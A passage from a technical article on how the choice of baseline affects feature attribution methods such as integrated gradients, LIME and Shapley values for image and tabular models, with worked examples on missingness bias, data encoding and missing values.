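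| Map being tested | Filled with black | Filled with white |
|---|---|---|
| Black-baseline map | 2, 2 (sum 4) | 3, 1 (sum 4) |
| White-baseline map | 3, 2 (sum 5) | 1, 1 (sum 2) |

A lower sum is better, so each map wins when the test uses the same colour as the map's own baseline.

The same holds for any linear model. If wᵢ is the weight of pixel i, replacing the pixel's value xᵢ with a filler value bᵢ lowers the output by

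wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

regardless of which other pixels have already changed. The output falls fastest if the pixels with the largest drops go first. But wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) is also the attribution that integrated gradients gives with baseline b. Integrated gradients therefore gets the best possible Deletion score whenever the test's filler matches its baseline.

Picard and colleagues proved the case where the filler is zero. In that case, the best methods are integrated gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion with zeros, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks. In a linear model, all four rank the pixels by wᵢxᵢ.

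Their other result concerns a test that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel instead of replacing it. The average change in output is then wᵢ/2, which doesn't depend on the pixel's value, and they conclude that plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad are best. The proof has a sign error. Adding positive noise to a pixel with a positive weight raises the output, so starting with the pixels that have the largest weights makes the output rise fastest, but Deletion gives better scores when the output falls. The conclusion would hold if the test subtracted the noise. The example still shows that changing how a test disturbs the pixels can change which family of methods scores best.

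Real classifiers aren't linear, so a baseline that matches the filler isn't guaranteed to score best. But in tests by Sturmfels and colleagues, the blurred baseline did well when pixels were replaced with blurred ones, which fits the same pattern. Anyone who uses an ablation test to choose a baseline has to choose a filler first, which poses the same problem as choosing a baseline.

### Removing information without creating strange images

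Picard and colleagues suggest judging a baseline by two measurements that need no heat map. The first is how much the network's class scores shrink as the baseline replaces more of the photograph, which indicates how much information the baseline removes. The second is the distance to the nearest training image. Existing baselines did well on one measurement or the other, but not both. Those that removed information efficiently also pushed the images further out of distribution.

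The researchers object to filling the gap with plausible content from a generative model, because the result can look natural and still contain the evidence that the classifier uses. They give the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test removes the snow, the generator uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with snow again. If the test removes the dog, the generator may add even more snow.

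They therefore argue that the baseline should depend on the model but not on the photograph. Their own baseline comes from feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image until a network responds to it in a chosen way. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a strength r and a position, or phase, φ. The method fixes the strengths at the average for the data set, so that the result has roughly the texture of a photograph, and searches for the phases that minimise

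‖ g(image(r, φ)) ‖²

where g gives the activations that the network passes to its last layer. If they all reach zero, the last layer receives nothing from the image and the scores come only from its built-in constants.

This baseline gave a better trade-off than the fixed ones, removing more information while staying closer to the training images. That is partly by design, since the search lowers the activations that produce the class scores. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may not find the best solution. It produced very different images for nine networks trained on ImageNet, which suggests that no single image is uninformative for every model. A developer who retrained a classifier would need to compute a new baseline. Each model's baseline is still one fixed image, so it has the same blind spots as any other fixed baseline.

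### Interaction effects that masking leaves or creates

A baseline can also fail by leaving traces of a feature or by adding a new one. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) look for both faults by examining how parts of an image act together. A network might recognise a bird's head only when the forehead, eyes and beak are all visible. Hiding the forehead should then remove the whole effect of that combination. If blurring only softens the forehead, some of the effect remains. If black patches cover all three parts, their outline may form a dark bar that triggers a different response.

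The measure uses the same hybrid outputs v(S) as the Shapley value. For two parts p and q, the interaction effect is

v({p, q}) − v({p}) − v({q}) + v(∅)

This is what the pair contributes beyond its two parts separately. For larger sets, the formula likewise adds and subtracts the outputs for all their subsets so that the effects of smaller combinations cancel.

Ren and colleagues give an example in which the right baseline is known. The model is (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), and the input is (3, 4). With baseline (2, 3), the output is 0 when only one variable takes its input value and 1 when both do, so the explanation is a single interaction effect of 1, and each variable gets a Shapley value of 0.5. With baseline (1, 1), the output is 2 when both variables are at baseline, x_p alone has an effect of −4, x_q alone has an effect of −3, and their interaction has an effect of 6. The Shapley values become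 −1 for x_p and 0 for x_q. Changing only the baseline has turned one joint effect into four terms and made x_q seem irrelevant.

On real images nobody knows the right baseline, so the researchers compute a ratio:

R = (total effects in the masked image − total effects in white noise) / total effects in the original image

The totals ignore the signs of the effects, and R is averaged over images. The noise term accounts for the small effects that any image produces. An R of 0 means that the masked image produces no more interaction effects than white noise. An R of 1 means that the masked image's total exceeds the noise level by as much as the original image's total. If R is above 1, the masking must have created new effects.

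Ren and colleagues used 20 images from MNIST and 20 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and masked random squares.

| Values used for the masked squares | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.174 | 0.663 |
| Average over the data set | 0.304 | 0.804 |
| Blurred copy | 0.416 | 0.729 |
| Values drawn to fit the visible squares | 0.378 | 0.403 |
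| Learned values | 0.219 | 0.121 |

Zero is by far the worst choice for the MNIST digits, where the average does better than the blur. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, zero beats both, and the average is the worst of the three. These figures are rough, with 20 images per data set, but they don't support a universal default.

The learned values come from a search for the baseline that minimises the effects of small combinations, because a wrong baseline tends to break one large effect into many small ones. The search minimises much the same quantity that R measures, so its low R scores are less surprising than they look. R also has no clear target value, because even a perfect baseline would not remove interactions among the squares that remain visible, and R need not be 0. It is more useful for comparing baselines on the same masks than for showing that one of them carries no information.

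### Dropping patches instead of replacing them

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and ran a ResNet-50 on the results. The predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model labelled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the photograph.

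*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Nonlinear Saliency Maps* (Rosenzweig, Cvetković and Rosenzweig, 2021) reports much the same for several networks. Once more than 20% of the pixels were masked, the networks labelled the image a puzzle piece or something similar, whatever it showed. The labels make some sense, because a photograph with square holes does look like a puzzle, but they are a response to the mask.

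Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. Replacing black with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias, but some information remained, because people could still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph showed.

The bias also damages explanations. LIME covers random patches of an image with a filler colour, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the attributions. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight filler colours, and for the ResNet the highest-ranked patches agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen patches would.

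In a Deletion-style test, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the ResNet's prediction about as quickly as removing random patches. Removing the patches ranked highest in LIME explanations of a different network worked equally well. The holes disturbed the ResNet so much that their location hardly affected the result.

Vision transformers can avoid this problem. They cut the photograph into patches, attach a position to each one, and process the patches as a set of any size. Jain and colleagues left the unwanted patches out of the set, so they needed no filler. The transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. LIME explanations no longer depended on a filler colour and clearly outperformed random ones.

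Dropping patches is the best solution so far to the problem of imitating missing parts of an image, but it doesn't work for a convolutional network such as the ResNet, which needs a complete rectangular image. A transformer can only keep or drop a whole patch, so Jain and colleagues could not use dropping for an explanation method that fades patches gradually. Integrated gradients has the same problem because it needs blends of the image and the baseline. A Shapley calculation also needs the model's output with every patch gone, an input unlike any image the network was trained on.

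Filling patches with black can still bias a transformer's predictions. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) cites work in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out. But Jain and colleagues found that dropping patches reduced the bias further than blacking them out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan, then answered "healthy" when irrelevant patches were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible.

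Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random masking. If the shares are p before and q after, the bias is

Σ over all classes c of q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

Suppose a model predicts "tumour" for half of a set of scans, but for only 10% after masking. The bias is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. A bias of zero means the shares of predictions haven't changed. The calculation needs neither a heat map nor the correct labels, so it is easy to add. It can miss errors that cancel out, for instance if masking changes equal numbers of predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" and from "tumour" to "healthy".

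Retraining is another option. When Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random, the bias shrank and LIME did better than chance. But the explanation then applies to the retrained network, which may work differently from the one in use.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that takes less computation, applying a linear correction to the network's class scores without changing the network. They fit the correction so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the intact one. On the brain scans, it improved both LIME and Shapley-based explanations. But some random masks must cover the tumour, and the correction still learns to predict "tumour" in those cases. It can therefore hide a loss of evidence that an explanation should show.

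### Attributions that hardly depend on the baseline

Some published results suggest that it matters little whether the baseline carries information. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) explains predictions through concepts such as "striped" for a zebra. It applies integrated gradients to feature maps, the grids of activations inside a network, instead of to pixels. For each concept, it adds up the attributions of the associated activations, which gives one number per image and class.

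Their usual baseline sets all of these activations to zero. To test this choice, they also tried average feature maps and random noise as baselines on three networks, with five concept-class pairs, 200 images per pair and seven layers. The resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original scores. The average differences were between 0.009 and 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though in the deepest layer the noise baseline shifted the scores by 0.047 on average.

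The scores are stable, but they are coarser than a heat map. The correlations compare how images rank by concept score, so the attributions within an image could change without affecting the result. A zero activation after a ReLU is also much closer to absence than a black pixel is, because it usually means that the unit has not detected its pattern. De Santis and colleagues give good evidence for using a zero baseline with their own method, but they don't show that a pixel map would be equally stable.

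### Whether a better path can rescue a poor baseline

Integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the image. Some researchers blame its faults on the blended images along that line, and use generative models to replace the line with a curved path of more realistic images. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods usually also replace the black baseline with noise, so an improvement could come from either change.

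Completeness holds along every path, so with both ends fixed, a new path can only move credit from one pixel to another.

For the model x₁ × x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight-line path attributes 0.5 to each feature. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, the output stays at 0 while x₁ rises and then increases to 1 as x₂ rises, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. The attributions add up to 1 on both paths.

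The choice of path can affect the attributions only where features interact. If the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every path gives the same attributions. The two-pixel model with the black and white pixels is such a sum, so with a black baseline its black pixel gets zero attribution along any path.

In a real network, pixels do interact, and a curved path can help with this blindness. A pixel that is black at both ends may become lighter in the middle of the path and receive some credit there. This can't happen on a path where every pixel moves steadily towards its final value. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* used a zero baseline and reported better results, so the path can matter in practice.

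Kavak and Wachinger tested how much learned paths contribute, using photographs from three data sets, two classifiers and nine measures of quality. They used two generative models to trace each photograph back to its own noise image, which served as the baseline. They first replaced each curved path with a straight line between the same two images, which gave 48 comparisons per generative model.

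For the diffusion model, the straight line was significantly better in 33 comparisons and worse in 3. For the other generator, PixelDiT, it was better in 10 and worse in 13, with no clear difference in the other 25. When the researchers kept the straight lines but paired each photograph with another photograph's noise image, the Deletion score improved in all 12 combinations of data set, classifier and generator.

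They then discarded the generators and drew each baseline from ordinary random noise, clipped to the valid range of pixel values. The table shows averages over the three data sets and two classifiers. The last column gives the similarity between maps for the correct class and a random other class, so a lower value means that the map depends more on the class it is explaining.

| Baseline and path | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
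|---|---|---|---|
| Black, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.612 |
| PixelDiT noise, learned path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| Diffusion noise, learned path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.613 |
| One random noise image, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.527 |
| Sixteen random noise images, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.400 |

A single noise image with a straight-line path did at least as well as either generator on these averages. Using sixteen noise images did better still, but took sixteen times as much computation. To check whether the extra computation alone explained the improvement, the researchers used the same amount on sixteen different paths from one noise image. Averaging over baselines was better than this in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in 1.

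Most of the benefit credited to these learned paths seems to have come from dropping the black baseline. Kavak and Wachinger did not test methods that build their paths inside a generative model's compressed representation of images, so a useful learned path may still exist.

Their Deletion and Insertion tests also need a filler, for which they used the average colour of the training images. That colour is usually closer to the middle of the noise than to black, which may have helped the noise baselines. However, the similarity between classes involves no filler, and sixteen noise images had the lowest value on that measure too.

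## Why tabular data has no obvious zero-information baseline

In *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) needed baselines for two networks, one that classified handwritten digits and one that predicted deaths among prostate cancer patients. They used a black image as the baseline for the digits. They found no equivalent for the patients, because it "makes little sense to define a patient whose features contain no information", so they used the average of the training data as the baseline instead.

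A black image seems to work for digits because it has four properties at once:

- It is a valid input, since a camera with its lens covered could produce it.
- People see nothing in it.
- The model's score for the class being explained is near zero.
- One value serves every feature. All pixels share a scale, so 0 means black everywhere in the image.

Sundararajan and colleagues mentioned all but the last, which is obvious for pixels. They also knew that a baseline can have some of these properties and lack others, because the zero vector they used for text networks is not a valid input. A row of a table usually lacks at least one of the four, and which one depends on what the columns contain.

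### One patient, three explanations

Suppose a hospital model computes a patient's risk from blood sugar g, in milligrams per decilitre, and age a, in years:

f = ((g − 90)/30)² + a/50

The risk from blood sugar is lowest at 90 and rises on either side, while the risk from age rises steadily. A 50-year-old patient with a blood sugar of 60, which is too low, has a risk of 1 + 1 = 2. Because the model adds a function of blood sugar to a function of age, integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same attributions. Each feature's attribution is the change in its own term from the baseline to the patient.

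| Baseline (blood sugar, age) | Risk at the baseline | Attribution of blood sugar | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 9 | −8 | +1 |
| Average patient (120, 40) | 1.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Healthy patient (90, 40) | 0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |

All three explanations are complete. The attributions add up to −7, 0.2 and 1.2, which is 2 minus the baseline's risk each time.

With the zero baseline, low blood sugar appears to have protected the patient. The arithmetic is correct, because 60 is far safer than 0, which is fatal. A doctor who read −8 as "blood sugar is not the problem" would be seriously mistaken.

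The average baseline, with a blood sugar of 120, gives no attribution to this patient's blood sugar of 60. The model predicts the same risk at both values because they are equally far from 90. On the straight line from 120 to 60, the predicted risk falls until blood sugar reaches 90 and then rises by the same amount, so the slopes cancel. But the model does use blood sugar for this patient, because a small rise from 60 would lower the predicted risk.

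The healthy baseline attributes half of the patient's total risk to blood sugar, which is probably closest to what a doctor wants to know. But choosing that baseline requires knowing that 90 is a healthy value, which can't be learned from a row of zeros or an average of the data.

The blood sugar example comes from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, which also considers a patient whose recorded value really is 0. In our model, such a patient aged 50 has a risk of 10. With a zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution of 0, and the only nonzero attribution is +1 for age. The explanation misses the cause of death for the same reason that a zero baseline misses the black parts of the killer whale.

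Looking for a row with a near-zero score doesn't help much either. The model's risk is exactly 0 for the row (90, 0), but that row carries a lot of information because it describes a newborn with healthy blood sugar. The same problem affects models with two outcomes in general. For example, in a loan model, a near-zero probability of default is also a near-certain prediction of repayment. In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) therefore look for a row whose output lies at the user's decision threshold.

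Some measurements have a zero set only by convention. Suppose a model of electricity demand adds 0.1 for every degree Celsius. On a day at 20 °C, temperature gets an attribution of 2 against a baseline of 0 °C. If the same table lists temperatures in Fahrenheit, a baseline of 0 means −17.8 °C, and the attribution rises to about 3.8, even though the weather and the predictions are the same.

### Zero after standardisation

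Developers often standardise numerical columns before training a network, subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Izzo and colleagues point out that the zero vector then equals the average row.

Suppose the standard deviations in the hospital's data are 30 for blood sugar and 20 for age. The patient's values (60, 50) become (−2, 0.5). If we write u for standardised blood sugar and v for standardised age, the same model is

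f = (1 + u)² + 0.8 + 0.4v

The patient's risk is still 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2. With a baseline of zeros, blood sugar gets (1 − 2)² − 1² = 0 and age gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Before standardisation, a baseline of zeros gave −8 for blood sugar and +1 for age. Both results pass the completeness check, and the software reports no error in either case. Kindermans and colleagues caused the same kind of change by shifting the pixel values of their digits, but standardisation is a routine step that people don't take to alter an explanation.

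Other kinds of scaling change the attributions again. Some developers rescale each column to run from 0 to 1, so zero stands for that column's lowest value in the training data. If the lowest blood sugar was 40 and the youngest patient was 18, the attributions become −1.78 and +0.64.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that zero and the mean both make intuitive sense as baselines for tabular data but might give different results. In this example, blood sugar matters with zero as the baseline but not with the mean. The mean has the advantage of not depending on the unit of measurement, but it does depend on who is in the data. If the hospital recomputed it for a healthier population with an average blood sugar of 105, the patient's blood sugar would get +0.75 instead of 0, even if the model stayed the same.

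### Categories and yes/no answers

A column of categories has no midpoint and no natural zero. A lender might record the purpose of each loan as a number, with 0 for a car, 1 for education, 2 for a home and 3 for medical costs. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) uses a column with codes 0 to 3 to show that a zero baseline can make attributions meaningless, because 0 is one of the categories.

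Suppose the model adds 0.1 to the risk for a car loan, 0.3 for education, 0.2 for a home and 0.4 for medical costs. If car loans have code 0, a zero baseline compares every applicant with someone seeking a car loan. A medical loan then gets an attribution of +0.3, and a car loan always gets 0. If the lender had given code 0 to education instead, the medical loan would get +0.1. Integrated gradients also has to run the model on values such as 1.5, which is halfway between the codes for education and a home but does not represent any loan purpose.

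Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous columns in their data and turned text categories into integers. If those integers start at 0, as they usually do, a row of zeros contains the average value in each continuous column and an arbitrary category in each text column.

One-hot encoding replaces the loan-purpose column with four columns, one per purpose, and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other three. Four zeros are a possible baseline because they mean no purpose at all, which a person might well regard as missing. But no real applicant has such a row, so the training data can't determine what the model should output for it.

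The loan model shows why this matters. Here are two versions of it:

| | Constant for everyone | Car | Education | Home | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Version B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Every real applicant has exactly one loan purpose, so the two versions make identical predictions for each of them. Both predict 0.4 for a medical loan. But if the baseline is four zeros, version A attributes 0.4 to the medical purpose and version B attributes 0.3. Data about real applicants can't show which attribution is right. Some developers remove the redundancy by dropping one column, such as the one for cars, but then a row of zeros again means a car loan.

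Training can remove the ambiguity. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018), the baseline is a molecule whose atom features are all zero. The researchers wanted the network to output a neutral 0.5 for this empty molecule, and found they had to add it to the training data. Each batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the empty one labelled 1, and 33 copies labelled 0. With this training, the network learned to output 0.5 for the empty molecule.

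This gives the empty molecule a known, neutral score, but only because the researchers trained the network to produce it. Someone who receives a finished model can't assume it was trained this way. The added examples also covered only the fully empty molecule, so blends of the empty molecule and a real one may still be unlike anything the network was trained on.

Yes/no columns have a simpler fault. Izzo and colleagues note that if 1 records that something is present and 0 that it is absent, a zero baseline gives every absent item an attribution of 0. Suppose a lender's model is

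risk = 0.6 − 0.4 × employed

where "employed" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An applicant without a job has a risk of 0.6, and the zero baseline gives employment no part in it. Now suppose the lender stores the same fact in a column called "unemployed":

risk = 0.2 + 0.4 × unemployed

The prediction is still 0.6, but the applicant's unemployment now gets an attribution of +0.4. Whether unemployment appears in the explanation therefore depends on how someone named the column.

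### Gaps that carry information

Real tables also contain empty cells, but these don't provide a neutral model for what "missing" should mean, because they are empty for a reason. Leng, Tsekhmistrenko and colleagues (2026), in *NANO*, distinguish cells whose values nobody observed from cells where no value applies. A customer whom the company has never contacted has no value for "time since previous contact". The empty cell carries information about that customer, which can help a model interpret the other columns. Filling it with 0 would make the customer look like someone the company had just contacted.

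A missing value can also be informative when the value exists but nobody recorded it. Leng and colleagues mention soil surveys that measured different properties in different campaigns, so the pattern of gaps partly reveals which campaign a sample came from. A baseline that copies such a pattern therefore contains this information.

### No neighbours, and rows that cannot exist

Blurring works for images because neighbouring pixels usually show parts of the same thing. A table's columns are in arbitrary order, so a blur would average quantities as different as age, blood sugar and postcode. Haug and colleagues included blur in their experiments by averaging it over 1,000 random column orders. This removes the dependence on any one order, but the blur still mixes different kinds of quantities.

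Columns do have other kinds of relationships, and a baseline can violate them. The cancer data that Crabbé and colleagues used contain two Gleason scores, which describe cell patterns in a tumour, and a grade. According to the medical rule they cite, the scores determine the grade. A total of 6 or less means grade 1, a score of 3 followed by 4 means grade 2, a score of 4 followed by 3 means grade 3, and a total of 8 means grade 4.

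Suppose a Shapley calculation compares a patient with scores 4 and 3 and grade 3 to a baseline patient with scores 3 and 4 and grade 2. The calculation switches each column separately, which produces eight combinations, and only the two original ones follow the rule linking scores to grade. The others include a tumour with scores 3 and 3 and grade 2, and one with scores 4 and 4 and grade 3. These impossible patients arise only from the mixing, since the baseline is an ordinary patient.

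The violations may matter less in this data set than the rule suggests. Crabbé and colleagues found entries that broke the rule, partly because some hospitals had used another convention and partly because someone had filled in missing values without regard to the rule. The training data may therefore have included a few such combinations. Cleaner data would have included none, so the network's output for them would be a guess.

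Using an average patient as the baseline creates a related problem. The cancer network has 26 inputs, which matches three numerical columns plus one input for each possible treatment, grade, stage and Gleason score. Averaging those inputs over the training data produces a row that no doctor could ever enter, for a patient who receives a fraction of each of four treatments and has a fraction of a tumour at every stage. Crabbé and colleagues could still interpret attributions against this baseline as differences from the population average.

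### Columns with a real zero

Some tables come much closer to having an equivalent of the black image. One example is the input to a spam filter whose columns count how often each of a thousand words occurs in an email. A row of zeros represents an email with none of those words. It is a valid input, a person would see nothing in it, and 0 has the same meaning in every column. Only the filter's score for that row needs checking, because the filter may have learned that blank emails are often spam.

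With this baseline, the attributions explain what the words in the email contributed, which is often what the user wants, but not what absent words contributed. If colleagues' emails usually contain the word "meeting" and this one does not, the word's absence may raise the filter's spam score, but "meeting" still gets an attribution of 0.

Whether this is acceptable depends more on what the column measures than on its data type. The number of late payments is also a count with a real zero. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.1 to the predicted risk for each late payment, and the average applicant has two. An applicant with none gets an attribution of 0 against a zero baseline and −0.2 against the average. An explanation that uses the zero baseline therefore omits the clean record, even though it is one of the strongest points in the application.

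A value of zero for late payments means that the borrower had none, while a zero-information baseline should represent a lender who doesn't know how many there were. This distinction is easy to miss with a black image, which seems both to contain nothing and to give no information. The same confusion can arise with medical recordings. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) points out that a disease may show up in them as the absence of a normal pattern.

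For counts and yes/no columns, a zero baseline is reasonable for explaining what the items present added to the output, but it is a poor choice if someone might want to know whether an item's absence raised or lowered the output.

### Models that accept a blank cell

The failures so far have come from having to put a number in every cell. In game theory, where Shapley values originated, a player can be left out of a group without anyone having to invent a value for that player. With a model that accepts blank cells, it seems possible to leave out a column in the same way.

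There are several ways to build a model that accepts missing values. XGBoost, a widely used program for tree ensembles, learns a default branch at each split and sends rows down it when the value used at that split is missing. Leng and colleagues review neural networks that learn a separate code for a missing value in each column, and others that leave missing columns out of the calculation, which is the tabular counterpart of dropping patches from a vision transformer.

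Recent tabular foundation models also accept missing values. These models are trained in advance on a very large number of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without the usual training. The model in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) was trained only on synthetic tables. It reads the user's training rows together with the row to be predicted. For each blank cell, it receives both a value and a flag that marks the value as missing, so it can distinguish a gap from a real 0.

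Leng and colleagues go a step further and allow a value to be partly missing. Let v be an estimate of the cell's value, e(v) the list of numbers with which the network encodes it, and b the code that the network has learned for "not observed" in that column. With a confidence α between 0 and 1, the network receives

α × e(v) + (1 − α) × b

At full confidence, the formula gives the ordinary encoding of v. At α = 0, the estimate drops out, so a blood sugar of 0 and a blood sugar of 120 produce the same input. A missing value should behave this way, and no filler number can achieve it. Unlike dropping image patches, the formula also provides a gradual path from missing to present. Leng and colleagues designed it for making predictions, but in principle integrated gradients could use that path.

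Preprocessing can easily remove these benefits before the data reach the model. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), a comparison of tabular models, replaced missing categories with −1 and other gaps with 0 when preparing data for an earlier version of TabPFN. This makes an unrecorded blood sugar look identical to a blood sugar of 0. Using blank cells as a baseline therefore requires checking that preprocessing leaves them blank.

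### Whether "missing" means "no information"

A model that handles missing values well will use whatever it can infer from the fact that a value is missing. For example, if a hospital's doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect a disease, a missing result means that they did not suspect it.

| | Patients | With the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered the test | 200 | 80 | 40% |
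| Doctor did not order it | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

Someone who knows nothing about a patient, including whether a doctor ordered the test, should estimate the risk at 10%. But in this table a blank cell means that no doctor saw a reason for the test, which is strong evidence that the patient is healthy. A well-trained model that uses only this column will therefore predict a risk of 2.5% for a blank cell.

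This distorts any explanation that uses the blank as its baseline. If a patient's test result is typical of those tested, so that the model predicts a 40% risk, the test column gets an attribution of 37.5 percentage points. That attribution comes from a doctor having ordered the test, since the result itself doesn't change the risk among tested patients.

A blank is uninformative only if, among patients who match in the other columns, the disease is equally common with and without the blank. Developers can get closer to this by hiding values at random during training. Suppose they hide half of the 200 test results. Of the 900 patients whose result is now blank, 60 have the disease, so the model should predict about 6.7% for a blank. That is closer to the overall rate of 10%, but the real gaps still lower the figure. It would reach 10% only if the developers hid every result, and then the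 model could learn nothing from the test.

Designers of predictive models have little reason to stop their models from using missing values as information. Leng and colleagues argue that the input layer should preserve the statistical information in missing values, because it improves predictions. But a zero-information baseline must give the model no information, so a blank cell becomes less suitable as a baseline the better the model uses missing values.

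A model can also accept blanks without having learned what they mean. If a column had no gaps in the training data, XGBoost had no examples from which to learn a sensible default branch for missing values. TabPFN-3 would presumably have to rely on what it learned from synthetic tables. A completely blank row is harder still, because a model trained on rows with one or two gaps may never have been trained on an empty one. It will still return a number, which may look as reasonable as any other.

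*Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) removed between 20% and 80% of the values from several training data sets and compared the resulting Shapley values with those from the complete data. XGBoost could train and predict with the gaps left in place, but in most of the experiments its Shapley values differed the most from the originals. Methods that filled the gaps first usually came closer. The experiments did not test blanks as a baseline, but they give a further reason for caution, because they suggest that handling gaps automatically doesn't guarantee a stable explanation.

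### Removing the column altogether

The closest equivalent to a zero-information baseline for a column is a model trained without that column. In the hospital example, a model trained without the test column would predict 10%, because its inputs don't show who had the test. Retraining most models for every combination of columns would take far too long, but it is practical with TabPFN, which can be fitted to a new table in a single pass through the network.

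The shapiq library computes Shapley values and related measures. Its documentation page *Explaining TabPFN* describes a method that deletes the absent columns from both the training table and the row being explained, then fits TabPFN to what remains. The method needs no filler and creates no hybrid rows, so it cannot produce an impossible combination of grade and Gleason scores.

An ordinary attribution measures how one fixed model's output changes when an input changes. This method fits a separate model for every combination of columns, so it measures something slightly different from what a user may have in mind. If the table also has a column for a drug that doctors prescribe after a positive test, a model without the test column can rely on the drug column instead, and the test may seem less important than it was to the full model. The typical tested patient from the hospital example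 would still get 30 points for the test column, because having any result reveals that a doctor ordered the test.

Deleting every column leaves no features to fit a model on, but the Shapley calculation still needs an output for that case. shapiq uses an average prediction, which it computes from data or takes from the user. In its documentation example, the average is 2.086 and the prediction for the row is 0.859, so the attributions must add up to −1.227. The average comes from many rows, so no single row has to serve as the baseline.

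Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, also starts from the mean prediction, but its documentation recommends a different explainer, which fills in the absent columns. The software can then process the training table once and reuse the result. Prior Labs reports that this reuse makes explanations more than 120 times faster on large data sets, bringing the time down to 1.08 seconds per explained row for a table with 200,000 training rows and 500 columns. But someone again has to decide which values to fill in.

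## Choosing one baseline row for a table

The simplest way to fill in absent columns is to take every value from the same row. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes attributions based on a single baseline as perhaps the easiest to understand, but adds that someone must choose the baseline. It also cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an "informative reference". A hospital could use a patient with healthy values, and a bank could use an applicant who only just qualifies. Developers who can't name such a row either take one from the middle of their data or search for one that produces a particular model output.

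### Mean and median rows

The mean row is easy to compute, and comparing a case with it shows how the case differs from the average one. It is easy to confuse with the average prediction, which is a different baseline. In the patient model from the previous section, the average patient has a blood sugar of 120, an age of 40 and a risk of 1.8. The average of all the patients' risks is 2.8, because risk rises on both sides of 90 and the spread in blood sugar adds 1 to the average. A patient with a risk of 2 is therefore 0.2 above the average patient but 0.8 below the average risk.

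*Explainable AI for survival analysis* (2024) points out that the average prediction belongs to no particular individual, so a doctor who uses it as a baseline compares the patient with an artificial one who may not be plausible.

The mean row at least has a value in every column, but some of those values can be impossible. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) uses the passenger list of the Titanic, where the average passenger is partly male and travels in a class between two real ones. For the passenger it examines, a substantial part of the Shapley values came from unrealistic combinations of column values. But sex and passenger class would have remained the two most important columns even if those contributions had gone to other columns.

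A median row is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean row. If five applicants earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $1 million, their mean income is $228,000, which is far from all five incomes, while the median is $40,000. In a yes/no column, the median is the more common answer. One-hot columns are still a problem, though. If no loan purpose accounts for more than half of the applicants, the median of each purpose column is 0, so the median row has no loan purpose. Taking each column's median separately can also combine values that rarely occur together.

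Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight versions of the Shapley value, including versions with a zero row and a mean row as the baseline, on five data sets about risks such as credit default and fraud. In a deletion test where lower scores are better, the zero row scored 0.11 and the mean row 0.19. The mean row's attributions were also unstable, changing too much after small changes to a case, and were not concentrated on a few columns. The deletion scores are weak evidence for zeros because deletion tests can favour a baseline that resembles the values they use to replace deleted ones.

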